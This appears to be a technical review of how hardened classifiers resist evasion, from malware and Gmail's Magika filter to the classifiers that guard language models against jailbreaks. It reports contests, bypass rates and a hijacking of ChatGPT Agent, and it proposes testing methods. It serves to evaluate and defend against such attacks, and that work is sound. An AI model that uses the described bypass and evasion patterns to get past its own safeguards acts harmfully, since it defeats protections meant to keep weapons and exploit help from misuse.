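The researchers tested the whole filter with one malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They had to remove its file extension because Gmail seems to send any file named as a PDF to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account they controlled. They don't report whether Gmail had blocked the file before they altered it, so the test doesn't show how much the misrouting contributed.

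### The defence

Nasr and colleagues first tried retraining Magika and keeping the new parameters secret, which forces an attacker to practise on a substitute model. With one substitute and ten changed bytes, the attack succeeded on 35% of files, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the real model. But an attacker who trained many substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them did nearly as well as one who had the real model. Secretly changing which parts of a file Magika reads also failed to stop the attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with up to 4,096 substitutes.

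Adversarial training also gave disappointing results. Training against attacks that changed ten bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against attacks that changed 15 lowered it to below 90%. Once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, the attack soon succeeded almost every time.

The defence that Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes before Magika reads them. It splits the bytes into blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block with a secret key. Identical blocks remain identical after scrambling, so a network trained on scrambled files can still learn to recognise the opening bytes of a PDF. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added more rounds, because these hid too many patterns. An attacker without the key can only train substitutes on files scrambled with other keys, and changes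 that fool those substitutes rarely fool the real model. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

In their abstract, Nasr and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes before the defence, and 20% of the time with 50 bytes after it. However, the first attacker had the model itself, while the second had 512 substitute models and no key. It is fairer to compare attackers who both rely on many substitutes. Without scrambling, such an attacker comes close to the white-box success rate of about 90% with ten bytes. With scrambling, the rate is 20% even with 50 bytes. This is still a large improvement, though the researchers accept that an attacker with the key and the hardened model could still succeed.

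The study therefore supports calling the hardened model "more robust" in the sense that attackers who have to practise on substitute models succeed less often with a given number of changed bytes. It is weaker evidence that each attack takes more effort. In most common file formats, an attacker can freely change over 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes, so changing more than 50 takes almost no extra effort. With enough changes, even random ones misled the hardened model.

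These tests also count an attack as successful if it misroutes a file, and nobody measured how much more malware Gmail's scanners caught after the change. Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks no longer work on the deployed system, but they give no measurements from it. They also did not test it with a long series of queries, although they acknowledge that a large search could get past the defence. Anyone could attempt such a search by sending files to their own Gmail account and seeing which ones arrive.

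### A contest between strangers

Nasr and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks on it. In an earlier contest, separate teams designed the attacks and the defences without knowing what they would face. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020), in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search*, report that nine teams took part and submitted four attacks and five hardened detectors. The contest's organisers co-wrote the paper with the team from Delft University of Technology that won the attack track and tied for first place in defence.

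The detectors were neural networks that checked which of 22,761 Windows functions a program uses. The attackers started from 3,800 malicious programs and could only add functions. They made these changes in feature space, without building the altered programs. The organisers also ran three standard attacks that used full knowledge of each detector. The table shows evasion rates for the best of those three and for the two most successful blind attacks, GRAMS (from the Delft team) and ENA.

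| Detector | Unaltered malware missed | Best standard attack, full knowledge | GRAMS, blind | ENA, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.9% | 99.9% | 93.9% | 84.7% |
| AME-AT, a mixture of networks | 5.8% | 6.3% | 44.3% | 29.6% |
| Random choice of hardened networks | 6.8% | 8.5% | 27.2% | 6.2% |
| Trained on GRAMS | 8.0% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Smaller monotone network | 10.8% | 10.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
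| Larger monotone network | 5.4% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The AME-AT detector shows why outside attackers are useful. If its developers had tested it with the three standard attacks, they would have seen an evasion rate of about 6%, hardly more than the share of unaltered malware it missed. But GRAMS evaded it on 44.3% of samples without access to the detector.

The other two blind attacks evaded the ordinary network on 94% and 100% of samples but never evaded a hardened one. Against the monotone networks, malware altered by the standard attacks evaded detection no more often than unaltered malware, and malware altered by the blind attacks did so less often, as expected from the monotonicity proof.

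Blind attacks, which are made without knowledge of the detector, can also make it look more robust than it is. When Verwer and colleagues at Delft ran GRAMS with full knowledge of a detector like the one they submitted, 16% of samples evaded it. In the contest, under 5% did. They attribute the difference to the attack being blind and to the extra training they gave the submitted detector. A blind contest can therefore supplement an adaptive attack by people who know the detector, but can't replace it.

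### What attackers do outside the laboratory

Real attackers may not use gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradients. A security company also gave the researchers data on about 9,000 samples from July 2022 that its phishing detector was unsure about. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. The NIST taxonomy's example of cropped and blurred images comes from this study, although the taxonomy puts the number of samples examined at 4,600.

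This is only weak evidence that attackers don't use gradients, because a successful gradient attack could make a detector confident that a page is benign, and the page would then not be among the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove their claim. Later papers sometimes claim more than the data support. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes the 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector, but the detector had sent them to experts for review. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detectors, but relies on Apruzzese's earlier work as evidence.

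Newer evidence on phishing comes from *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and examined 6,000 that detectors had missed. For the four detectors that look for brand logos, 35% to 76% of the missed pages had an obvious visual difference, such as a missing logo, added text or a new colour. These differences were not necessarily all attempts to evade detection. An outdated logo, the most common difference for two of the detectors, may only mean that the criminal copied an old page. Criminals also had little reason to study these detectors, which were academic models.

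Some attackers avoid the detector instead of trying to fool it. Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing, describes services that check each visitor and show the malicious page only to likely victims. Hardening a classifier can't help if its scanner receives a harmless page.

Malware authors test their work against detectors. In May 2025, US authorities seized four domains that offered help with avoiding antivirus software, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas (*Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*). One, AVCheck, let customers try their malware against several antivirus engines without raising alarms, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. The operation also took down crypting services, which disguise malware from antivirus programs. Dutch police told The Record that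 crypting was an "essential step in deploying malware".

An attacker who disguises a file, checks it and tries again is doing a decision-based search, so laboratory attacks such as EvadeHC resemble this practice more closely than gradient attacks do. The reports don't show how many customers automated the process.

*EMBER2024* (2025), a malware dataset, includes 6,315 malicious files that all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal initially missed. An ordinary detector released with the dataset caught 94.48% of malware in the normal test set at a false positive rate of 1%, but *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the detector did substantially worse on the missed files. These files would make a useful additional test for hardened detectors, although some may have escaped detection only because they were new.

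### Making attacks cost more

An operator can make attacks take more time or more accounts without making the detector harder to fool. If a search needs 1,000 queries and the operator allows each account 50 a day, the attacker needs 20 accounts or 20 days, but the evasive file still exists. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) reports that, for phishing detectors, reasonable query limits made attacks less efficient without changing which evasions were feasible, though very strict limits could stop more of them.

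Query limits are less effective against skilled people. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team made 320 queries and relied entirely on its own expertise. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* reports that one team fooled all seven detectors with all ten pages. Limits also have no effect on tests run through a service like AVCheck, because the vendor never learns of those tests.

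Frequent updates shorten the time an evasive file works. If a file costs $1,000 to produce and earns $200 a day, it has to evade the filter for more than five days to make a profit. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks are especially impractical when operators keep retraining the detector. But retraining can also undo earlier hardening, as McFadden and colleagues found with Android detectors.

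Additional layers of checks can make it harder to evade a filter and to search for ways to evade it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, whose first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so an attacker can't easily tell which change helped.

Layers help most when each can block a file by itself. If one layer misses 20% of an attacker's files and a second misses 10% for unrelated reasons, only 2% get past both. In Gmail, however, Magika helped decide which scanner would run, so fooling it could also keep the right scanner from running. Gmail's check on file extensions gave some protection even when Magika failed, because the researchers had to send their PDF without an extension. The file still opened normally on Ubuntu, but recipients with other systems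 might have had to add the extension themselves.

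## Do the classifiers that guard language models withstand determined attackers?

Companies train their language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help making chemical weapons, but users keep finding ways around these refusals, usually called jailbreaks. Some companies therefore run separate classifiers alongside the model. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Other classifiers look for instructions hidden in the web pages and files that a language-model agent reads.

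Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trains its classifiers:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what is allowed (explaining high-school chemistry) and what isn't (purifying restricted chemicals).
2. Have a language model without safety training write many requests and answers of both kinds.
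3. Vary these by translating them, rewording them and applying known bypass methods.
4. Train language models to classify the results, along with a pool of harmless requests.

Step 3 is a form of adversarial training, so these are hardened classifiers. Most of the published figures compare a model that has classifiers with one that has none, so they don't isolate the effect of hardening. Sharma and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models instructed to act as classifiers, which blocked fewer bypass attempts, refused more harmless requests and cost more to run than the hardened classifiers. Adding more kinds of variation in step 3 generally raised the share of attempts caught at a fixed false positive rate.

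### Grading answers without a sandbox

A malware tester can run a file and see whether it still does harm. Nobody can safely test weapon instructions by following them, and an answer can be right, wrong or too vague to use. Anthropic instead has a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of details that appear in answers from a model without safeguards:

relative detail = rubric points in the answer / average rubric points in the unguarded model's answers

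In most of Anthropic's tests, an answer counts as a success if it scores at least half the unguarded model's average. If that average is 8 points, an answer needs at least 4.

A rubric is a much weaker test of whether an attack worked than a sandbox, because it measures what an answer mentions, and an answer can mention the right things without being very useful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful people in their first contest had mainly exploited the grading. They believe many high-scoring answers were far less helpful than their scores indicated.

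Altering a prompt to get past a classifier can also spoil the answer, just as random changes to a malicious PDF often break it. A model with no safeguards at all gave a detailed enough answer to only about 16% of a sample of prompts from that contest, probably because people had changed the questions so much to avoid the classifiers. With both classifiers in place, the figure was 0.5%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by applying two bypass methods to a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. The second score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but an attacker who can choose between the methods will pick the first, which leaves a good deal of the model's ability intact.

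Anthropic focuses its tests on universal bypasses, single methods that work on nearly every dangerous question in a field. It does so because making a weapon takes many steps. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, a figure based on their most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the details for a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal bypass removes that protection because the same method works on nearly every step.

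### A contest and a public trial

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a contest with prizes of up to $15,000. It later opened another version to the public for a week in February 2025 and published the results in a web post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Prototype contest | Public trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
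| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, with one retry for most of the contest | Automatic grading during the trial |
| People who got answers to every question | None | Four |
| Universal bypasses | None | One, plus a borderline case |

Anthropic's headline figure for the prototype, "over 3,000 hours", is close to the lower end of the estimate. None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions at half the unguarded model's detail, though nine answered more than six. At full detail, no participant answered more than six questions, even across all their reports.

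One report did seem to contain a universal bypass, but the cause was a programming error that let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged its answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers, which is fair for judging the classifiers alone, but the answers would have been just as useful to an attacker.

A more serious problem is that the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Refusing so much helped it resist attacks, but no company could sell a chat service that refused so often.

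The improved version was much more usable. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant, though refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests with thousands of bypass attempts, the unguarded model blocked 14% and the guarded one more than 95%. Some of the attempts used methods absent from the classifiers' training, but they came from a prepared collection and nobody adjusted them when they failed.

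Participants in the public trial could adjust their attacks. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If the trial had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic would have had a second null result to report.

The second event did not exactly repeat the first, because the classifiers, questions and feedback all differed. Anthropic points out that the automatic grader made the trial easier than a real attack, since a criminal would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week, although in normal use it could update them.

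The results also do not show that the prototype was harder to bypass. If people found universal bypasses of the prototype at the trial's rate, one per 3,700 hours, there would still be about a 28% chance that they would find none in a 4,720-hour contest (e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 0.28). This calculation assumes that every hour is equally productive, which overstates the productivity of the early hours of a search, when people are still learning how the system behaves.

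### A cheaper successor

Further testing exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers, partly because the output classifier checked only the answer, which can look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. They then reduced the computation it needed in two stages.

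Paid testers attacked each version. A method counted as a high-risk bypass if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with half the detail it gives when unguarded. The last column shows how much computing each version uses, with the older system set at 100.

| System | High-risk bypasses (attempts) | Methods that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
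|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 (695,000) | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 (226,000) | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 (569,000) | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 (198,000) | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

All four systems refuse very little ordinary traffic, so this is a fairer comparison than any that involves the prototype. The final system's lower cost is beyond doubt. Its first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

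final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the larger classifier together did better than either alone on a fixed set of old bypass attempts, apparently because they make different mistakes. But an exchange that the probe classifies as harmless never reaches the larger classifier, much as a misrouted attachment in Gmail never reached the right scanner. The probe's low threshold reduces this risk by sending the larger classifier roughly a hundred times as much traffic as the system finally refuses.

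The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate of the third system in the table, that chance is about 48%, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be luck. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed between tests.

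A footnote in the paper matters more than these rates because it reports that experts outside the programme found universal bypasses of the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid participants had found no method that got the third system to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal bypass of the final system. Its test involved an estimated 1,736 hours of work, but only about a third as many attempts as the test that missed the third system's universal bypasses.

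### Hours of expert work

Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own product. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has attacked the safeguards of several companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it reported finding universal bypasses in every system it had tested. The answers obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

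The Institute also measured how long an expert needed to find a universal bypass for questions about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. It took ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The Institute doesn't name the systems. It attributes the general progress to new layers of protection, including classifiers like Anthropic's, along with better safety training and faster repair of known bypasses, so the progress can't be credited to classifiers alone.

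Expert time measures the effort each evasion takes, so it still distinguishes two systems when both have an evasion rate of 100%. But it depends on what the expert already knows. The ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour one required a new method, so part of the difference reflects what others had already published. If someone published the new method before the company repaired the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but a novice could copy an existing one.

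The hours an attack takes also vary widely with the target. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of the Institute gave five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies often build classifiers for only one kind of danger, and the Institute adds that fields with few harmless uses may be easier to protect without refusing legitimate requests. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success rates.

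Test results also depend on how much access the testers have. Anthropic gave the Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), direct access to its classifiers' scores, and reports that this helped them find weaknesses faster. That helps a company that wants to find weaknesses before attackers do. But ordinary users don't see the scores, so an expert with this access may find a bypass in fewer hours than an equally skilled criminal would need.

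On hidden instructions, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two software flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to attackers. After more work, CAISI combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack and got past several AI-based protections, succeeding about 50% of the time. The test covered the whole product, so it doesn't show how well any one classifier performed, but it is another case where an early failure to find an attack was misleading.

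### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, this happens in under 5% of sessions.

Tests before release had found few bypasses. SC Media reported that a public contest with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work had produced no universal bypass and only two narrow ones, for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. Outside partners found a handful of others.

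Within three days of the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was minor, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same code. The company had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and in its view the bypass only let through requests within that margin.

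Whether the classifier failed therefore depends on what counts as failure. It let through a request that Anthropic had meant it to block, which is an evasion in the sense used for malware. But the attackers gained nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere, so by Anthropic's standard the harm was small. The company has proposed to judge bypasses by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily others can discover them. These criteria are sensible for deciding how urgently to respond but less suitable for measuring a classifier, because under the first one the same bypass becomes less serious whenever a rival releases a better unguarded model.

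Outsiders have difficulty settling disputes over whether a bypass worked. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that when a researcher publicly claimed another bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information already publicly available. A malware researcher whose evasion claim was disputed could share the file for others to run.

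Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure covers only that method, which the classifier was built to stop. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

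### The same attacks on four models

In July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI ran the same search against four companies' models. It built attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, which is a looser standard than getting answers to all eight of Anthropic's questions. The results come from the group's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

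| Model | Universal bypasses, random attacks | Universal bypasses, expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The gap is far too large to be chance, and it shows that strong protection against known attacks is achievable. But we can't credit the classifiers alone, because FAR.AI attacked whole systems, including whatever safety training each model had. A complete comparison would also need systems that refuse harmless requests at the same rate.

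The zero results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol apply to combinations of techniques that the developers could have read about and trained against. The $14,200 figure is likewise a lower limit that applies only to this search. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". Adaptive attacks are a harder test, and in late 2025 they defeated most of the dozen language-model defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

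## How should a hardened detector be tested against an ordinary one?

A test of hardening should change only the hardening. Anthropic's tests of its successive classifiers also changed the guarded model, the questions and the prizes, so they can't show how much each change to the classifiers contributed. Published guidelines cover only parts of such a test and conflict on some points.

### What to decide before attacking

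Before the first attack, testers should write down:

- what the attacker knows about the detector;
- which changes the attacker may make, and how the oracle decides that a sample still works;
- the budget in queries, computing time and human hours;
- the false positive rate at which they will compare the detectors;
- how many seeds they will use and how they will choose them.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute unless it specifies the attacker. The claim that a detector "resists evasion" can be both, because a vendor can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and a critic can get past the detector by rewriting the malware from scratch. Specifying the attacker before testing also stops testers from waiting for the results and then picking the attack budget that makes their detector look best.

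The same guidelines require attacks to stay within the stated limits. An attack that exceeds them may be informative, but it doesn't refute the claim. A developer could abuse this rule by setting limits that no real attacker would respect, so testers should base the permitted changes on what malware authors can do and separately report any attacks outside the limits.

Testers should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Gmail's scrambling key only partly meets the first condition, because Google would have to retrain Magika on files scrambled with a new key.

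The guidelines differ on how determined the attacker should be. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* assumes an "infinitely thorough" attacker who takes whatever time the best attack requires. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, assume a novice with less than $30,000. They sketch how a developer could argue that a language model's safeguards keep risk low, and that argument depends on how much effort would deter a novice. The thorough attacker suits a claim that no evasive sample exists, while the limited one suits a claim about how much effort evasion takes. A novice is probably too weak an attacker for testing a malware filter, because novices can buy disguised malware from specialists.

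### An ordinary twin and a lower threshold

Testers should compare the hardened detector with an ordinary one that is trained on the same files, uses the same features and type of model, and is tuned just as carefully. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common faults in each. One of the ten faults is a poor choice of detectors for comparison. They recommend including simple models, and Gimenez and colleagues' results support this advice, because a plain random forest did about as well as their specially designed network.

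A twin also shows how much the hardening contributed. Bostani and colleagues criticise studies that report a model's robustness only after hardening. An attack might evade a hardened random forest on 30% of seeds and a hardened SVM on 50%. If the rates before hardening were 35% and 95%, hardening helped the SVM far more, even though the forest is still harder to evade.

Adversarial training adds malicious files to the training set, which can make a detector more likely to flag any file as malicious. To check for this, testers can train a second twin detector with the same number of extra malicious files, but without the evasive changes.

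The comparison also needs a control, which is the ordinary twin with its threshold lowered until it has the same false positive rate as the hardened detector. Lowering PDFrate's threshold to 0.35 was enough to make Dang and colleagues' searches fail on most seeds. A hardened detector that flags more benign files than its twin may have gained its resistance in the same way. If the control resists the attacks equally well, the operator could have had the same protection without hardening.

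Matching false positive rates matters even more when the detectors have different designs. A monotone detector and an ordinary one may need different features. If so, testers can't build two versions that differ only in the monotone constraint, and have to compare whole designs. They can still set both detectors to the false positive rate the operator can tolerate. An operator choosing between two finished products will also want results at the settings the vendors ship.

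Arp and colleagues warn against setting thresholds on the test files, which can make a detector look better than it will be in use. Testers should set them on separate files and then measure the false positive rates on the test files. Measuring those rates precisely takes many benign files. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 benign files, its measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100 false alarms in 100,000 files, the range narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

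Accuracy can't replace this comparison. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) points out that a method with 60% accuracy at spotting manipulated images may be very useful if it never flags natural ones, but worthless if it flags many. The share of malware in the traffic matters too. If there are 100 benign files for every malicious one, more than half the alarms will be false from a filter that catches 90% of malware at a 1% false positive rate.

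Guidance for language-model safeguards is less consistent on this point. In 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps, from stating what the safeguards must achieve to deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. The Institute's summary of the steps doesn't mention how often safeguards refuse harmless requests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, does recommend that developers publish false positive rates on harmless prompts, along with how easily users can bypass the safeguards.

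### Seeds, oracle and power

The testers should draw the seeds at random from recent malware and use the same seeds to attack both detectors. The seeds should be newer than the training files, because training on later samples gives a detector information it wouldn't have in use. Neither detector should have trained on versions of the seeds.

Both detectors must catch a seed before it is altered, so the test excludes malware that either one misses unaltered. The testers should report those misses too, because a detector that is harder to evade can still stop fewer attacks. For example, a detector that catches 60% of unaltered malware and resists evasion on 90% of what it catches stops 54% of attacks. One that catches 95% and resists evasion on 60% of what it catches stops 57%, although its evasion rate is four times as high.

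The oracle needs its own test. Testers can run each seed several times to see how often the sandbox misses the seed's behaviour, and run deliberately broken files to see how often the oracle accepts them. They should also rerun every evasive sample on a clean machine, because an oracle that accepts broken files inflates the evasion rate.

Attacking the ordinary twin is a first check on whether the attack is strong enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends removing only the defence and attacking what remains. If the attack fails there too, the attack is probably at fault. Success against the twin isn't enough, however, since the hardening may block this attack and leave others open. Planting evasive samples in the hardened detector tests for that more directly. A long random search is also useful, because if it finds evasive samples that the main attack misses, the main attack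 can be improved.

### Different attacks for different detectors

Running one fixed attack against both detectors can favour the hardened one, because the attack's developers will usually have tuned it on ordinary detectors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that tests by attackers who ignore the defence are of very limited use. When Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, they began by reading each paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable. They then designed an attack around those reasons and revised it after each attempt.

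The testers should attack both detectors, spending the same number of hours on each. Half of the testers should start with the hardened detector and half with the ordinary one. Otherwise, the detector that everyone attacks second will face more experienced attackers.

At least one attack should stay hidden from the defender until the detector is final. McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors resisted attacks that used familiar pieces of code but failed when the pieces were new, so the hidden attack should make kinds of changes that training didn't cover. An outside team is best placed to design it, and the AI Security Institute's principles also call for third parties to gather or review the evidence. If the defender revises the detector after seeing the results, the next test needs a new hidden attack.

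Testers should also try every sample that evades one detector on the other. This transfer test takes almost no extra work and shows what an attacker could achieve by developing samples on a detector other than the target. It may also find evasions that the direct search missed. When testers make samples on a substitute model, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends one as similar as possible to the defended model, so the ordinary version of the hardened detector is an obvious choice.

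A seed then counts as evaded if any of the attacks succeeded on it. If two attacks each evade a detector on 20% of seeds, the combined rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, depending on how much the seeds overlap. Averaging the two attacks or reporting only the better one would hide the effect of that overlap. The same attacks have to count against both detectors, or the one tested with more attacks will look worse.

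*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that attackers with full knowledge should do better than attackers without it, since they can do everything the others can. Bostani and colleagues call it a common mistake in testing to assume that full-knowledge attacks are the worst case. The first claim is correct for the best possible attacks, but the warning from Bostani and colleagues is fair for the attacks people actually run. In the malware contest, one hardened detector held up against standard full-knowledge attacks but often failed against a blind one. Testers can avoid choosing between the two kinds of attack by running both and combining the results seed by seed.

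### How long to keep searching

The evasion rate at a single budget may depend more on when the testers stopped than on the detector. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the search should continue. The paper also argues that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps of a gradient attack but not 1,000.

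This is harder to do for malware because a sandbox test took about 45 seconds in Dang and colleagues' experiments. At that speed, 20,000 tests would take 250 hours for one seed and up to 50,000 machine-hours for 200 seeds. Testers could first try the larger budget on 20 randomly chosen seeds and extend it to the rest only if it produces new evasions.

A curve that levels off is a reason to stop spending, but it doesn't prove that the remaining seeds are safe.

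### Recording costs when some searches never finish

Testers should record what each evasion cost, with detector queries, sandbox tests and human hours listed separately. Dang and colleagues give an example of how to combine such costs:

cost = detector queries + 0.5 × sandbox tests + 0.01 × changes to the file

These weights suit an attacker who has to query a remote mail filter that may block the account. An attacker who can test files privately against a copy of an antivirus product would give queries a much lower weight. With separate records, readers can apply their own weights.

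Some protections are easier to measure separately. Banning testers every time they trigger an alarm would slow the study, so Clymer and colleagues propose telling testers when they would have been banned and adding a time penalty. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The same method would work for a mail filter's query limits. This method assumes that the protections don't affect each other, so the testers should also attack the complete system at least a few times.

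Searches that end without an evasion are harder to include because the testers know only that evasion would take more effort than they used. Leaving these searches out makes evasion look too easy, because the omitted seeds are the hardest ones. Recording the effort needed as equal to the search limit has the same effect, though usually a weaker one.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They call such observations censored and handle them with survival analysis. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to attacks on language-model agents, measuring time by the number of attack plans tried. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) does something similar for conversations that put a language model under repeated pressure. It reports some medians as "7.8+" rounds because many of those conversations had not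 failed when the test ended.

The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the shares of searches that fail to find an evasion at each stage, counting only those still running. Take 100 searches, of which 20 succeed within 100 queries. A machine then breaks down and stops 30 of the other 80. Of the 50 still running, 10 succeed by 200 queries. The estimate is:

share of seeds not evaded after 200 queries = (80/100) × (40/50) = 64%

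The estimated evasion rate is therefore 36%. Treating the 30 stopped searches as failures would give 30%, and dropping them would give 43%. The method assumes that the stopped searches were no harder or easier than the rest. If testers give up on the seeds that look hopeless, the estimate will be too high.

Talokar and colleagues plot the share of successful attacks against the number of plans tried, and summarise the curve by adding up its values. With a limit of ten plans, an agent that always fails on the first plan scores 10, one that always fails on the tenth scores 1, and one that never fails scores 0. The score distinguishes systems that have the same final attack success rate but take different amounts of effort to break. It depends on the limit, so scores are comparable only between tests with the same limit.

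They also estimate hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that, at each stage, a seed that has not yet been evaded is half as likely to be evaded next on the hardened detector as on the ordinary one. Their model compares detectors within each harmful request, as a malware tester would within each seed. It also assumes that the ratio stays constant, so testers should plot the full curves. A detector that resists evasion well for 1,000 queries and then fails quickly could have the same average ratio as one that is slightly better throughout.

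### An invented example

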